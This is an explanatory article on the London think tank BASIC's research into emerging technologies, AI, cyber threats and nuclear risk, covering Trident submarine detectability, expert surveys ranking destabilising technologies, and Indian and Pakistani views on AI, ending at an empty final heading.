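# The British American Security Information Council (BASIC) on emerging technology, AI and nuclear risk

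## BASIC and its first studies of technology and Trident

The British American Security Information Council (BASIC) is a think tank in London, founded in 1987, that works on nuclear disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation (keeping nuclear weapons from spreading to more states). Much of its work is arranging meetings between officials and experts from rival states, and it also publishes research. Since 2015, some of that research has covered emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), which are new technologies, or new uses of old ones, that could change military power or behaviour. Examples include artificial intelligence, cyber weapons, hypersonic missiles and autonomous vehicles. BASIC studies whether these technologies make nuclear war more likely and what states could do about it.

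BASIC is a small organisation with a team of 20, most of it in London, and a presence in Berlin and Rome, according to the profile *BASIC* on the website of the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. It takes no core funding from any state, but governments can pay for single projects, as Canada did for later work on military AI. For the early technology studies, BASIC thanks British Pugwash, the Network for Social Change and the Polden-Puckham Charitable Foundation on its *Technological Risk* page. BASIC exists to promote disarmament, and its critics pointed this out when it began writing about the weaknesses of Britain's nuclear submarines.

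### Why a hidden submarine deters

Trident is Britain's only nuclear weapon system. Its four Vanguard-class submarines each carry eight ballistic missiles and forty warheads on patrol, and at least one submarine is always at sea. According to *Hacking UK Trident* (Abaimov and Ingram, 2017), the submarine on patrol moves at about walking pace through a planned "box" of several thousand square miles, and only three or four people on board know exactly where it is. The crew listens for messages but almost never sends one, because a transmission could give away the submarine's position.

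An enemy that destroyed London could not count on destroying that submarine too, and the submarine could then fire. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack is called a second-strike capability. When every nuclear-armed rival has one, none of them gains much by striking first or racing to build more weapons. Analysts call this condition strategic stability.

A submarine must stay hidden, but its crew must also be able to receive an order and trust it. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which leaders receive warning, make decisions and send orders about nuclear weapons. In Britain only the Prime Minister can authorise a launch. The order goes to a naval headquarters at Northwood, outside London, and from there to the submarine, where two officers must authenticate each stage. The usual channel is very low frequency radio,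 which reaches about 20 metres below the surface and carries roughly 300 bits a second, or a few hundred words a minute. If the commander concludes that the government no longer exists, he opens a safe and follows a handwritten letter that the Prime Minister left there.

An adversary could therefore weaken Trident by finding the submarine or by tampering with the systems and messages it depends on. BASIC's first two studies examined these possibilities in turn. Either could do harm without an attack, through inadvertent escalation, in which one side's actions worsen a conflict because they affect the other side in unintended ways. For example, if a navy fills a strait with underwater drones to look for ordinary torpedo-carrying submarines, its rival may conclude that the drones are looking for its nuclear missile submarines and put its forces on alert.

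### Could anyone find the submarine?

BASIC carried out the first study jointly with British Pugwash, the UK arm of an international movement of scientists concerned with weapons of mass destruction. Pugwash led the work and BASIC supported it closely, according to British Pugwash's *Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Future of SSBNs, September 2016 Conference*. (An SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles.) Seventeen scientists, engineers and academics from Britain and the United States met for a workshop in May 2016, and a larger conference followed in London on 13 September.

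In their record of the conference, *Impact of emerging technologies on the future of SSBNs*, Naughton and Brixey-Williams (2016) trace the worry that missile submarines could be found to a Pugwash meeting in the early 1970s, where a scientist reported that almost no technical barrier to ocean-wide surveillance remained. Over the next twenty years, strategists mostly concluded that neither superpower could destroy all of the other's missile submarines at once. Longer-range sonar and cheap drones later renewed doubts about whether the submarines were safe.

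Sound travels further in water than light or radio, so most searches for submarines use sonar, either by listening or by sending out a pulse and waiting for the echo. Nicholas Makris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a method that treats the ocean as a channel. A pulse that spreads in every direction weakens with the square of the distance. One trapped in the channel spreads only sideways and weakens in proportion to distance, so at ten times the range it is ten times weaker instead of a hundred. His team could image an area 100 kilometres across about every 90 seconds, and had detected herring shoals and an inflated fire hose about ten metres long. By listening alone, it had located whales across 400 kilometres. But whales call to one another, and none of his examples involved a submarine trying to hide.

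A steel hull also disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Navies demagnetise their submarines, and David Caplin, a physicist at Imperial College London, assumed for the sake of argument that a very good treatment leaves 0.1% of the magnetism behind. The remaining field fades with the cube of the distance. About a hundred metres away it is weaker than the Earth's own field, and at 30 kilometres it is 27 million times weaker still. Caplin thought a superconducting sensor might still register it at that range, but picking it out from the background would be very hard, and the sensor needs cooling with liquid nitrogen. A single aircraft can detect a submarine magnetically from up to about 500 metres away. Some participants proposed using a thousand small drones instead. If each drone matched the aircraft's range, they would cover a little under 800 square kilometres at any moment, which is a tenth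 or less of a single patrol box.

David Hambling, a science journalist, reviewed the more speculative methods of detecting submarines, such as artificial whiskers modelled on those of seals, which can follow a fish's trail through the water, and sensors for the faint light that plankton give off when disturbed. He thought Russia might have been secretly tracking submarines by their wakes for twenty years, though he had no direct evidence for this.

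The stronger case rested on combining data from many modest sensors on cheap vehicles. Russell Wynn of the National Oceanography Centre in Southampton already had more than 40 robotic craft available. The small surface ones cost tens of thousands of pounds, compared with £75 million for a research ship, and some underwater types could wait at a narrow passage for weeks or months. Sebastian Brixey-Williams, then BASIC's project leader and now its executive director, argued that a hunter could detect a submarine at such a passage and then follow it, without having to search the open ocean. He expected reliable trailing to become technically possible within about a decade, though he added that someone would still have to be willing to pay for it.

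Paul Schulte, a specialist in defence studies at Birmingham and King's College London, doubted nearly every step of this. He argued that a submarine can outrun a battery-powered drone, and that a drone able to keep up would need its own reactor. Sea water blocks most radio, so the drone's owner could hardly control it. The navy under threat would use decoys and jamming, and would destroy any drone it caught near its base in a crisis. The attacker would also have to disable every submarine at the same moment, since a single survivor could retaliate. Members of the audience replied that a submarine makes noise when it sprints, which makes it easier to find, and that a network of sensors can track it without chasing it. Their answer on communication was weaker. Brendan Hyland, whose company sells underwater radio, said its range through sea water was around 40 metres; sound travels further but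 can carry very little data.

Tom McKane, a former director general for security policy at the Ministry of Defence, saw an evolution in the long contest between submarines and the forces that hunt them, and asked which other weapon system would give Britain a better second-strike capability. The best reply is that detection technology can be updated far more often than submarines. Britain's next missile submarines, the Dreadnought class, should enter service in the early 2030s and stay until at least the 2060s. A navy can rebuild a submarine only a few times in its life, while the tools for finding it may go through dozens or even hundreds of versions.

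BASIC's *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Future of SSBNs*, a short notice of the event, reports that participants reached no clear consensus. Most agreed that the British fleet faced no immediate threat, and many wanted it described as potentially vulnerable rather than invulnerable. Paul Ingram, then BASIC's head, had been much less cautious in *Trident*, a news story in The Independent, where he warned that drones, better sonar and satellites were likely to make even a silent submarine detectable.

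Ten years on, some of these forecasts can be checked. The May 2016 workshop reported that developers of marine robots and sensors aimed to map and sense the entire ocean within five to ten years. In February 2026, three witnesses at the House of Commons Defence Committee's *One-off Session on Undersea Activity* (2026) described no such coverage. John Aitken, a former deputy director of submarines in the Royal Navy, had hunted Vanguard boats in exercises and found them "disappointingly quiet". Peter Roberts of the University of Exeter was asked whether AI could one day expose every submarine. He said this would need billions of sensors, at every depth, all in contact with one another. Aitken added that a warming Atlantic shortens sonar's range. Better software can get more out of a signal, but detection is limited by a shortage of signals and of the power and communications needed to collect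 them.

Aitken now works for Thales, which makes sonar for the navy, and an adversary that had learned to track British submarines would keep it secret. The third witness, Brett Phaneuf, builds uncrewed submarines and so has an interest in promoting them, yet he too said they would not make the ocean transparent. The public evidence from the first decade favours the sceptics of 2016, but the Dreadnoughts have about four more decades to get through.

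### "Hacking UK Trident"

Even a submarine that nobody can find relies on computers, and Ingram studied the cyber threat to them with Stanislav Abaimov, a doctoral researcher in cyber security at the University of Rome Tor Vergata. (BASIC's old programme page spells his name "Abeymov", but the report itself and the Arms Control Association's *Report of Note* use "Abaimov".) Their report came out in June 2017, a few weeks after the WannaCry ransomware attack locked computers across the National Health Service.

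Abaimov and Ingram argued that Trident could be hacked even though a submarine on patrol has no connection to the internet, a separation that engineers call an air gap. Officials had sometimes inferred from this separation that nobody could hack Trident, a claim the two called "patently false, and complacent". They agreed that the air gap severely limits what an outsider can do to a submarine at sea. But software has to be brought aboard at some point, and an intruder who reaches it earlier can hide malicious code in it that activates later. Their main precedent was Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. The plant's machines were also isolated, and contractors carried the program in without knowing it.

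Abaimov and Ingram saw weak points at different stages of a submarine's life. During construction, hundreds of companies supply parts and code, and the smaller ones are unlikely to withstand a foreign intelligence service. A spy could steal designs from them or plant a flaw for use years later. Maintenance creates similar risks because technicians replace and update systems and connect outside equipment to them, and the boats spend more than half their lives in port. A submarine is least exposed on patrol. The radio link is too slow to deliver a malicious program, so an attack would need a disloyal crew member, a false message or something planted before departure. The two thought only states had the resources for any of this, and they rated an unauthorised launch as highly unlikely.

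The more interesting part of their argument concerns how an intrusion affects each side's confidence in the deterrent. The attacker knows the intrusion has succeeded, but the defender may not. A leader who believes he has secretly disabled an enemy's deterrent may push harder in a crisis, while the enemy, who thinks it still works, sees no reason to give way. A commander whose instruments stop working properly cannot easily tell a fault from an attack, and may feel pressed to fire while he still can. Defence adds to the risk, because the surest way to learn what hackers plan is to break into their networks first, and the other side cannot tell that from preparation for an attack.

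Abaimov and Ingram used only public sources for the report and said that their conclusions were not definitive. Four of their illustrations are invented memos from a fictional foreign intelligence service. They relied on one sailor for their evidence of lax security at the Faslane base, William McNeilly, who went public in 2015 and whose name they spell three different ways. They made a reasonable case that routes into the system exist, but did not estimate how likely anyone is to get through.

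The Ministry of Defence did not engage with the details. Kentish (2017), in *UK's nuclear submarines vulnerable to 'catastrophic' cyber attack sparking nuclear conflict*, reported the ministry's usual position that submarines at sea cannot be hacked because they are offline. A rebuttal by UK Defence Journal included a fuller ministry statement, that the submarines "operate in isolation by design", but the ministry had not written it in answer to BASIC, since the blog Strategic Study India (2016) had already reposted an article containing it in January 2016.

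George Allison, the editor of UK Defence Journal, objected that the command system derived from Microsoft Windows, which had drawn most of the headlines, does not control the Trident missiles. He was right, and Abaimov and Ingram had themselves described it as a system for tactical information and torpedoes. Allison also pointed out that an offline submarine cannot be infected in the way the hospitals were, which is true but does not rebut the argument about shipyards and suppliers. His complaint that Abaimov and Ingram neither explained how an attack would work nor discussed the protections in place was partly fair. They had deliberately withheld detail, and their chapter on countermeasures gives general advice because the real measures are secret. Allison also reported that Britain and the United States were planning to upgrade Trident's missile software against cyber attack, which is hard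 to reconcile with the idea that the air gap is sufficient protection.

Naval Technology quoted an unnamed security consultant who worried more about power grids and water treatment, which are far easier to reach than a missile submarine. Her answer about the submarines was "probably no", and she asked the magazine not to hold her to it.

### From Technological Risk to global governance

BASIC ran this work as a separate programme called Technological Risk, or sometimes Emerging Technologies. Marina Favaro managed it from 2020 to 2021 and was succeeded by Chris Spedding, an engineer by training. Both wrote reports that tried to identify which technologies were more dangerous. Spedding has since left to set up an organisation called Loop Works and is now a non-resident fellow, although the old programme page still lists him as manager.

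BASIC's work on emerging technology now belongs to what was the Nuclear Responsibilities Programme, which had spent nearly a decade asking states, most recently India and Pakistan, what they owe one another and the world. Early in 2026 BASIC renamed it the Responsibilities and Global Governance Programme. The announcement is undated, but it appears in BASIC's list of posts after the New START treaty expired on 5 February and before the write-up of an event held on 18 February, so the change dates from February or the first days of March. In the announcement, *Nuclear Responsibilities Programme Renames to the Responsibilities and Global Governance Programme*, the programme's manager, Chiara Cervasio, explained that nuclear risks had become too entangled with AI, cyber and space for a purely nuclear programme to handle.

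BASIC therefore no longer has a separate programme on EDTs. Its *Programme on Responsibilities and Global Governance* page lists them as one of four areas, alongside nuclear weapons, outer space and the maritime environment. Cervasio runs the programme with four policy fellows (Mhairi McClafferty, Eva-Nour Repussard, Alice Spilman and Ching Wei Sooi) and a non-resident senior fellow, Nicholas Wheeler of the University of Birmingham. Repussard specialises in EDTs and missile proliferation, and Sooi mainly in space and nuclear weapons.

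## Two attempts to rank the technologies

Marina Favaro and Chris Spedding, who managed BASIC's technology programme one after the other, each tried to work out which emerging technologies matter most for nuclear risk. Favaro asked which could push an international crisis into nuclear war within ten years, while Spedding asked which could change the prospects for arms control over the longer term. Their lists overlap mainly on AI.

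### What could push a crisis into nuclear war

In *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, Favaro (2021) imagined a crisis between Britain and another nuclear-armed state and asked which technologies would make it more likely to end in the use of nuclear weapons. She did not consider what might start the crisis. King's College London published the study with support from the MacArthur Foundation, so it is not strictly BASIC's work. It grew out of a smaller trial in June 2020, the year Favaro took over BASIC's programme.

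Favaro used STREAM, the Systematic Technology Reconnaissance, Evaluation and Adoption Methodology, for both the trial and the main study. RAND, an American research organisation, had developed it for transport planning, and as far as she knew nobody had applied it to nuclear policy before. The researcher draws up a long list of technologies and cuts it down. Experts then score each remaining technology on how much it would affect a chosen outcome and how hard it would be to put into use. Because they answer the same questions about each one, the researcher can compare technologies as different as a laser weapon and a forged video.

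Favaro cut her list from 21 technologies to ten. In January and February 2021, 61 experts completed the survey, 58% from policy and 42% from science and technology. She asked them to score only what they knew well, and on average they scored 3.8 technologies.

Eight of the fourteen questions about each technology concerned its impact, for example whether it could help one side destroy the other's nuclear forces in a first strike, damage nuclear command and control, shorten the time for decisions or spread false information. The other six concerned its feasibility for Britain: how mature it was, and how far money, training, regulation, law and ethics, or technical problems might hold it back.

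Deepfakes, realistic forgeries of audio or video made with machine learning, show how the scoring worked. Favaro adjusted the scales so that a higher number always meant a greater impact or fewer obstacles. She set aside three follow-up questions and averaged the other five impact answers, which gave deepfakes an impact score of 3.71. The five answers about obstacles averaged 3.62, the feasibility score. Respondents rated the maturity of deepfakes at 7 on a nine-point scale, where 7 and above means ready for deployment. AI-powered cyber operations had almost the same impact score, 3.69, but scored 3.05 for feasibility.

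Favaro then used a clustering algorithm to group technologies that had received similar answers across the questions. The algorithm produced four groups but did not show what the technologies in each had in common, so she discussed this with seven of the respondents. She named each group after what its technologies do in a crisis: distort information, compress the time for decisions, thwart a nuclear attack, or illuminate the situation for leaders.

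| Technology | Impact | Feasibility for Britain | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles that destroy satellites | 3.84 | 2.68 | Compress |
| Satellite jamming and spoofing | 3.75 | 3.68 | Distort |
| Hypersonic missiles | 3.73 | 3.30 | Compress |
| Deepfakes | 3.71 | 3.62 | Distort |
| AI-powered cyber operations | 3.69 | 3.05 | Compress |
| Satellites that approach other satellites | 3.58 | 3.29 | Compress |
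| Robot swarms | 3.20 | 3.23 | Compress |
| Directed energy weapons, such as lasers | 2.83 | 3.41 | Thwart |
| AI for surveillance and reconnaissance | 2.75 | 3.74 | Illuminate |
| Small surveillance satellites | 2.44 | 4.29 | Illuminate |

AI appears in more than one place in this ranking. Deepfakes, which AI makes possible, are in the most worrying group, while AI for surveillance is near the bottom on impact. Respondents thought AI surveillance was more likely to help leaders understand a crisis than to mislead them, but they also recognised that an adversary might tamper with the system, or that it might contain errors its operators could not see.

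### The danger of distorted information

Favaro concluded that the technologies in the "distort" group may be the most dangerous, because they combine a high impact with few obstacles. She argued that a leader in a crisis needs to know what is happening, what the enemy can do and what the enemy wants. Much of this information comes through satellites, which detect missile launches and carry orders to the forces. Jamming drowns out a satellite's signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. A government that loses its warning satellites may be unable to tell whether an attack has begun.

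A deepfake video might spread in public faster than anyone can check it and put leaders under pressure to respond. If forgeries got into classified intelligence, leaders might stop trusting their own analysts. Favaro feared that a government that had to assume its intelligence was compromised might strike blindly, and perhaps first. She borrowed the term "wormhole escalation" from Rebecca Hersman, an American nuclear policy specialist, to describe a crisis that jumps from minor hostilities to the strategic level, skipping the stages at which leaders might have stopped.

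The tools are also cheap and common. By 2021 a phone app could make a convincing deepfake in seconds, and anyone could buy a GPS jammer online. In December 2019 a survey drone in Britain crashed into a house because of GPS interference, though investigators did not disclose the source.

The last step of the argument is the weakest. A leader who distrusts the available information might strike first, but might also wait or call the other side. Favaro asked how likely some technologies were to provoke a nuclear response, but she left this and other follow-up questions out of the averages. One of the five questions she kept was whether a technology could increase false information. Deepfakes and spoofing do that by definition, so part of their high score comes from the design of the survey.

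The ranking also depends heavily on feasibility. The top five technologies are within 0.15 points of one another on impact, and deepfakes and jamming stand out because Britain could adopt them easily. Yet in the crisis Favaro describes, Britain would worry mainly about what its opponent could do. She used Britain as a stand-in for other states and acknowledged that their obstacles might differ. They could differ greatly. Anti-satellite missiles came last for feasibility in Britain, but the United States, Russia, China and India had already tested them. AI-powered cyber operations lost points partly because of training needs and the laws of war, and a less scrupulous government might ignore those laws.

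If the respondents spread their answers evenly, each technology received about 23 sets of scores, which is too few to give much weight to gaps of a few hundredths of a point. Favaro tested whether scores really differed between groups and found that they always did. But the algorithm had used those same scores to form the groups, so the test was very likely to find differences. She acknowledged that the survey treated each technology separately, although real crises would combine them, and that experts can fall for hype.

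In May 2021, shortly before the study came out, Favaro and Williams (2021) summarised it in written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into technology and British foreign policy. They wrote as researchers from King's, where Heather Williams was a lecturer, not on behalf of BASIC. They proposed a law against some uses of a person's digital likeness, such as deepfake pornography, and support for technical standards that show where a video came from. They said NATO members should promise to keep a human involved in nuclear decisions. They also wanted Britain to track objects in orbit itself, perhaps with one radar in the Falklands and another in northern Scotland, so that it would not have to rely on conflicting reports from others. Britain, they said, should press the other nuclear powers to be more open about their doctrines, both through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and in the regular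 talks among the five nuclear states the treaty recognises.

Favaro and Williams told Parliament that the distorting technologies, deepfakes and jamming, were both the most impactful and the most likely to be developed, by Britain and by others. The survey scores only partly support this. The pair had the highest average impact of the four groups, but small satellites and AI surveillance looked easier to develop, and the survey had asked only about Britain. The evidence also refers to ten technologies but names only nine, omitting the satellite-destroying missile, which had the highest impact score of all.

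### The same question a year later

Favaro soon had a chance to test her ranking on other experts. After moving to the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy at the University of Hamburg, she and two colleagues surveyed 30 experts in the autumn of 2021, asking 54 questions about each of twelve technologies. The German foreign ministry paid for the work. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn 2022) describes the scoring as only "inspired by" STREAM, because it gave less weight to feasibility. The survey also looked further ahead, to 2040, and replaced the British crisis with US rivalries with Russia and China. Besides crises, the experts considered arms races and the protection of civilians in war.

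Much of the earlier ranking held. Experts judged four technologies most likely to destabilise a crisis: anti-satellite weapons, AI for information warfare (including deepfakes), directed energy weapons and hypersonic missiles. They again saw AI for surveillance and command as mostly helpful in a crisis, though they expected it to weaken the protection of civilians. They expected AI-powered cyber operations to do harm on all three counts, but placed their effect on crises in the middle of the range.

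They also thought that an attacker would probably use AI-generated falsehoods alongside a missile strike or a cyber attack rather than alone. Over time, these falsehoods might divide a government's security officials over which information to believe. Combining them with an attack makes Favaro's route from distortion to escalation more plausible, because the false information would arrive when leaders already had other reasons to fear an attack.

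Directed energy weapons changed rank the most between the two surveys. In 2021 they were third from the bottom on impact, and respondents called them "more defensive than offensive". The Hamburg experts imagined lasers blinding the satellites that watch for missile launches, or shooting down the few missiles a country could still fire after a first strike. The two surveys asked different questions, so their scores are not directly comparable. But a technology can apparently go from near the bottom of such a ranking to the top when experts picture a different use for it.

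Favaro and colleagues acknowledged the limits of surveys like theirs. Their experts expected all twelve technologies to be ready for use by 2040, the last year the survey asked about, and the researchers suspected that this date had influenced the answers. According to a review they cited, military forecasts made in the 1990s about 2020 were fairly accurate overall, but less so for technologies that gather and process information. In another review, of 95 predictions about when AI would reach certain goals, the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Expert scores are therefore least reliable for information technology and AI, the subjects of Favaro's most important findings.

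All 30 experts came from Western Europe and North America. The researchers recruited people for both surveys through their own professional networks, and some people may have answered both. The agreement between the surveys is good evidence of what this community believes, but weaker evidence that the community is right. Favaro and colleagues wrote that they had measured expert perceptions, "not objective reality".

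### What will change around the weapons

BASIC published its own report, *Mapping the Influence of Disruptive Technologies on Future Arms Control Agreements* (Spedding, 2024), in March 2024 with funding from Canada's Department of National Defence. Spedding surveyed the published literature and rated 22 technological trends himself, rather than using STREAM or asking experts for numerical scores. He then checked the results in interviews with an unstated number of specialists from outside nuclear policy.

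Spedding asked whether each trend could affect nuclear weapons and the missiles or other vehicles that carry them, how inspectors check that states are keeping an agreement, or the conditions in which states negotiate one. He rated each trend "somewhat influential", "influential", "very influential" or "step-change", which meant an entirely new capability, like those that came with the transistor or the internet. He listed milestones to watch for rather than predicting dates.

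His annex lists seven trends that directly affect weapon design, four that affect verification and eleven that affect the conditions for negotiation, with some trends appearing more than once. Only three trends have "step-change" in their headings, and all three are listed under the conditions for negotiation. These are autonomous cyber operations, AI-generated media and room-temperature superconductors. The annex contradicts itself about metamaterials, whose tiny structures bend light or sound in unusual ways and could sharpen images from inspection satellites. He rates them "very influential" for verification in the heading but calls them a step-change in the explanation underneath.

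Spedding expected AI that can make reliable decisions on its own to drive much of the rapid change in international security. Cyber attacks today take a long time to plan, and attackers often cannot reuse them. AI agents might launch new ones continually, which could upset already fragile relations between states. AI-generated media could make people distrust their governments and the press, and a sophisticated campaign could turn large parts of a population against an arms control agreement during a crisis. He rated AI advisers lower, as "influential". A government might look insincere to the other side if it used an AI adviser in negotiations, and reckless if it took military advice from one.

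He was more cautious about underwater drones that hunt missile submarines. He rated their influence on weapon design below the top two levels because they cannot keep up with a nuclear submarine, an objection Paul Schulte had raised in 2016.

Spedding expected the weapons themselves to change less, because they already do their job and must work reliably. Hypersonic gliders and nuclear-powered missiles may add options, but he expected them to remain a small part of any arsenal and not to make ordinary ballistic missiles obsolete. New materials could help a warhead survive the heat of re-entry, but engineers would first have to learn to make them in bulk and then certify them. AI can propose thousands of new crystal structures, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory. Most of these improvements will come gradually and be visible to specialists, so governments should have time to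 respond.

This reasoning is persuasive, but the numbers in the annex add little to it. The heading "Conditions for negotiation" was likely to collect the most entries because it is broad enough for Spedding to include better batteries and medical implants. The ratings also measure how much a technology would matter if it reached its full potential, not how likely it is to do so. Spedding gave room-temperature superconductors the highest rating despite suspecting that they may be close to impossible. Entries like this one will mislead anyone who reads the map as a ranking of risks.

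Because Spedding listed milestones, readers can follow some of his trends. For autonomous cyber operations, one milestone was the sale of AI agents for cyber security. Favaro had written in 2021 that machines might search for software vulnerabilities in the "medium term". In November 2024 Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Five years after Favaro's survey, its low feasibility score for AI-powered cyber operations looks out of date. Better models lower the technical obstacles, though they do not remove the legal and ethical ones that respondents had in mind. Since the impact score was already level with that of deepfakes, a new survey might well rank the two together.

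Spedding recommended that Canada set up a group of specialists for each important technology that would meet once or twice a year and publish a regular briefing. That seems enough for alloys and superconductors, but a briefing on AI could be out of date within months.

### Are the risks exaggerated?

Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, a report for The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, called the discussion of emerging technology and nuclear risk "often both alarmist and unspecific", with too much talk of machines launching missiles by themselves. They doubted that anyone can estimate the risks well, because nobody knows how the technologies will develop, how states will use them or how rivals will interpret that use, and because there has been very little nuclear war to learn from.

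Favaro and Spedding largely share this complaint. Favaro objected to treating "emerging technologies" as one broad danger, and her respondents singled out hypersonic missiles as overhyped. She also found two technologies that could make a crisis safer. Spedding's main conclusion responds to alarm about new kinds of nuclear weapon. But their methods are still open to hype, because an expert who has absorbed it will repeat it in a survey or an interview. Favaro's respondents still gave hypersonic missiles the third-highest impact score.

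In a summary on the centre's website, Ellison and colleagues wrote that alarmist accounts often exaggerate the risks in general, but that some specific threats are real. Their test is whether a technology weakens a state's second-strike capability, which it might do by making a first strike more effective or by disrupting command and control. Better defences for one's own nuclear forces can also alarm a rival. Ellison and colleagues too relied partly on a survey of experts, but under their test anyone who calls a technology dangerous must explain how it would threaten a state's ability to retaliate.

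Jamming the satellites that warn of an attack clearly meets this test, and so would forged material inside a state's intelligence system if it confused the people who order a response. A deepfake on social media less clearly meets it, because it leaves the missiles and the chain of command intact and could make nuclear war more likely only by influencing public opinion and leaders' judgement.

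## South Asia: expert surveys and crisis simulations

Favaro's surveys used hypothetical crises involving Britain or the United States. BASIC later asked similar questions of experts from India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed neighbours that both claim Kashmir, and in 2026 it watched teams from the two countries play through simulated nuclear crises. Official nuclear talks between the governments remain suspended, according to BASIC's *Responsibilities and Global Governance in South Asia*, so this work took place in unofficial meetings. Diplomats call these meetings Track 1.5 if some officials attend and Track 2 if nobody takes part in an official capacity.

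### The responsibilities approach

BASIC runs these meetings with a method from its former Nuclear Responsibilities Programme, which it founded in 2016 with the Institute for Conflict, Cooperation and Security at the University of Birmingham. Participants discuss what their states owe others, instead of defending their rights or trading accusations. BASIC's *Everything you need to know about the Programme on ‘Nuclear Responsibilities’* defines "obligations" as duties under national or international law. Responsibilities can also come from norms, which are shared expectations about acceptable behaviour and may be unwritten.

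Researchers first interview officials and experts in each country about how they see their own state's responsibilities, and participants at a national roundtable then discuss the question. After that, BASIC brings rival states together, with a common vocabulary and a chair who tries to keep the exchange respectful. BASIC refuses to call any country a "responsible nuclear weapon state", because a government may behave well in one area and badly in another, and the label could suggest that states can safely keep nuclear weapons for ever.

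BASIC thinks the method suits new technologies because treaties are hard to agree and leave large gaps. States can agree on a code of conduct for cyber weapons or military AI before there are laws to govern them. BASIC argues that norms can guide behaviour where there are no formal rules and can prepare the ground for law later, in answer to the objection that a code binds nobody and that a government under attack will ignore it. Norms also change over time. During the Cold War, giving ground troops the authority to launch tactical nuclear weapons was considered responsible, but many people today would call it reckless.

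India and Pakistan's record suggests that binding and non-binding promises can differ less than the objection assumes. India suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, a binding agreement on shared rivers, in April 2025. Yet the two countries have exchanged information about their nuclear facilities every year, however bad relations became, under a 1988 agreement not to attack those facilities. In both cases, compliance depends on whether each government still sees a benefit in keeping its word. BASIC's reply does not explain how to create that benefit for a technology in which one side is ahead.

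### What Indian and Pakistani experts feared

In early 2024 BASIC concluded that India and Pakistan each trusted the other not to force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear escalation. In *Perceptions of Emerging & Disruptive Technologies on Crisis Prevention & Management*, Repussard (2024) asked whether new technologies might destroy that trust. She used the same STREAM method as Favaro. Of the 109 specialists she invited, 44 answered in July and August 2024: 20 Pakistanis, 13 Indians and 11 from outside South Asia.

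The experts scored eleven technologies from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), with 4 as neutral. The questions covered crisis prevention, such as whether a technology might provoke an attack, and crisis management, such as whether it would damage nuclear command and control or shorten the time for decisions.

| Technology | Prevention: Indian score | Prevention: Pakistani score | Management: Indian score | Management: Pakistani score |
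|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for information warfare | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| AI for cyber operations | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| AI for weapons, including drones | 3.4 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| AI for command and surveillance | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Quantum technology for command and surveillance | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Hypersonic cruise missiles | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Jamming or disabling satellites | 3.5 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
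| Destroying satellites | 3.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Missile defence | 4.1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Lasers and other directed energy weapons | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Missiles with several warheads | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Respondents as a whole gave AI for information warfare the worst score for crisis prevention, which fits Favaro's concern about distorted information. For a crisis that had already begun, they worried most about attacks on satellites. The survey had no separate entries for drones and cyber weapons, so it does not measure what respondents thought of them without AI.

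Repussard wrote that Pakistanis saw almost every technology much more negatively than Indians did. Her scores support this for hypersonic missiles, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons, all areas in which India leads. The two groups nearly agree on AI, with scores at most half a point apart. This similar view of the danger is encouraging for anyone who wants the two countries to talk about AI. However, each group thought the other country had the more advanced AI for information warfare.

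Repussard suspected that experts are biased to worry less about weapons their own country has. That may be part of the explanation, but Pakistanis also have better reasons to worry, because Indian missile defence threatens Pakistan's ability to retaliate but not India's.

She also found that respondents gave worse scores to technologies they considered more mature, and inferred that opinion of a technology worsens as it develops, but a single survey cannot show opinions changing. The mature technologies also differ in kind from the immature ones. Respondents rated missiles with several warheads among the most mature technologies, yet scored them close to neutral. With only 13 Indian respondents, and many participants already known to BASIC or its contacts, differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

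### Why reassurance is hard

BASIC discussed the results with Indians and Pakistanis in Manama, Bahrain, in November 2024, and held a further meeting on remedies in Istanbul in February 2025. The resulting report, *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia*, edited by Repussard, Wheeler and Cervasio (2025), found that each side regarded its own technology as defensive and assumed that the other side knew this. In Manama, one participant said that their country's work on quantum computing would only protect it from cyber attacks. A participant from the other country answered that the same technology would make the first country's own cyber attacks more powerful.

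Missile defence causes a similar problem. Pakistan has responded to India's missile defences with a missile that carries several warheads and can overwhelm those defences. But this missile is a tempting target, since destroying it removes several warheads at once. In a crisis, Pakistan may feel pressure to fire it before losing it. India says it is arming against China. Holding back to reassure Pakistan would leave India more exposed to China, and Pakistan has no sure way of telling which country an Indian weapon is for.

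The discussions of AI were more balanced. Participants in Manama feared that a deepfake could start a crisis and that AI-driven cyber attacks would leave leaders less time to think, in a region where missiles can already reach their targets within minutes. They also thought that AI could help expose forgeries and detect intrusions with fewer false alarms.

Four Indian and Pakistani scholars, Rabia Akhtar, Ruhee Neog, Hina Pandey and Adil Sultan, turned the Istanbul discussions into proposals. The most concrete was to extend the 1988 agreement to cyber attacks on nuclear command and control. They also called for a ban on deploying fully autonomous weapons in the region, a joint working group of technical experts, and a promise from each government to keep humans in control of decisions in AI-enabled warfare. They suggested that the existing military hotline could carry questions about AI.

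Repussard and colleagues saw little chance of binding arms control and recommended norms for the short term. But some participants in Istanbul thought that even a voluntary promise about human control was politically impossible unless the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty made one first. They feared giving up technologies that other countries already had, a concern that can stall norms as well as treaties.

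### The crisis of May 2025

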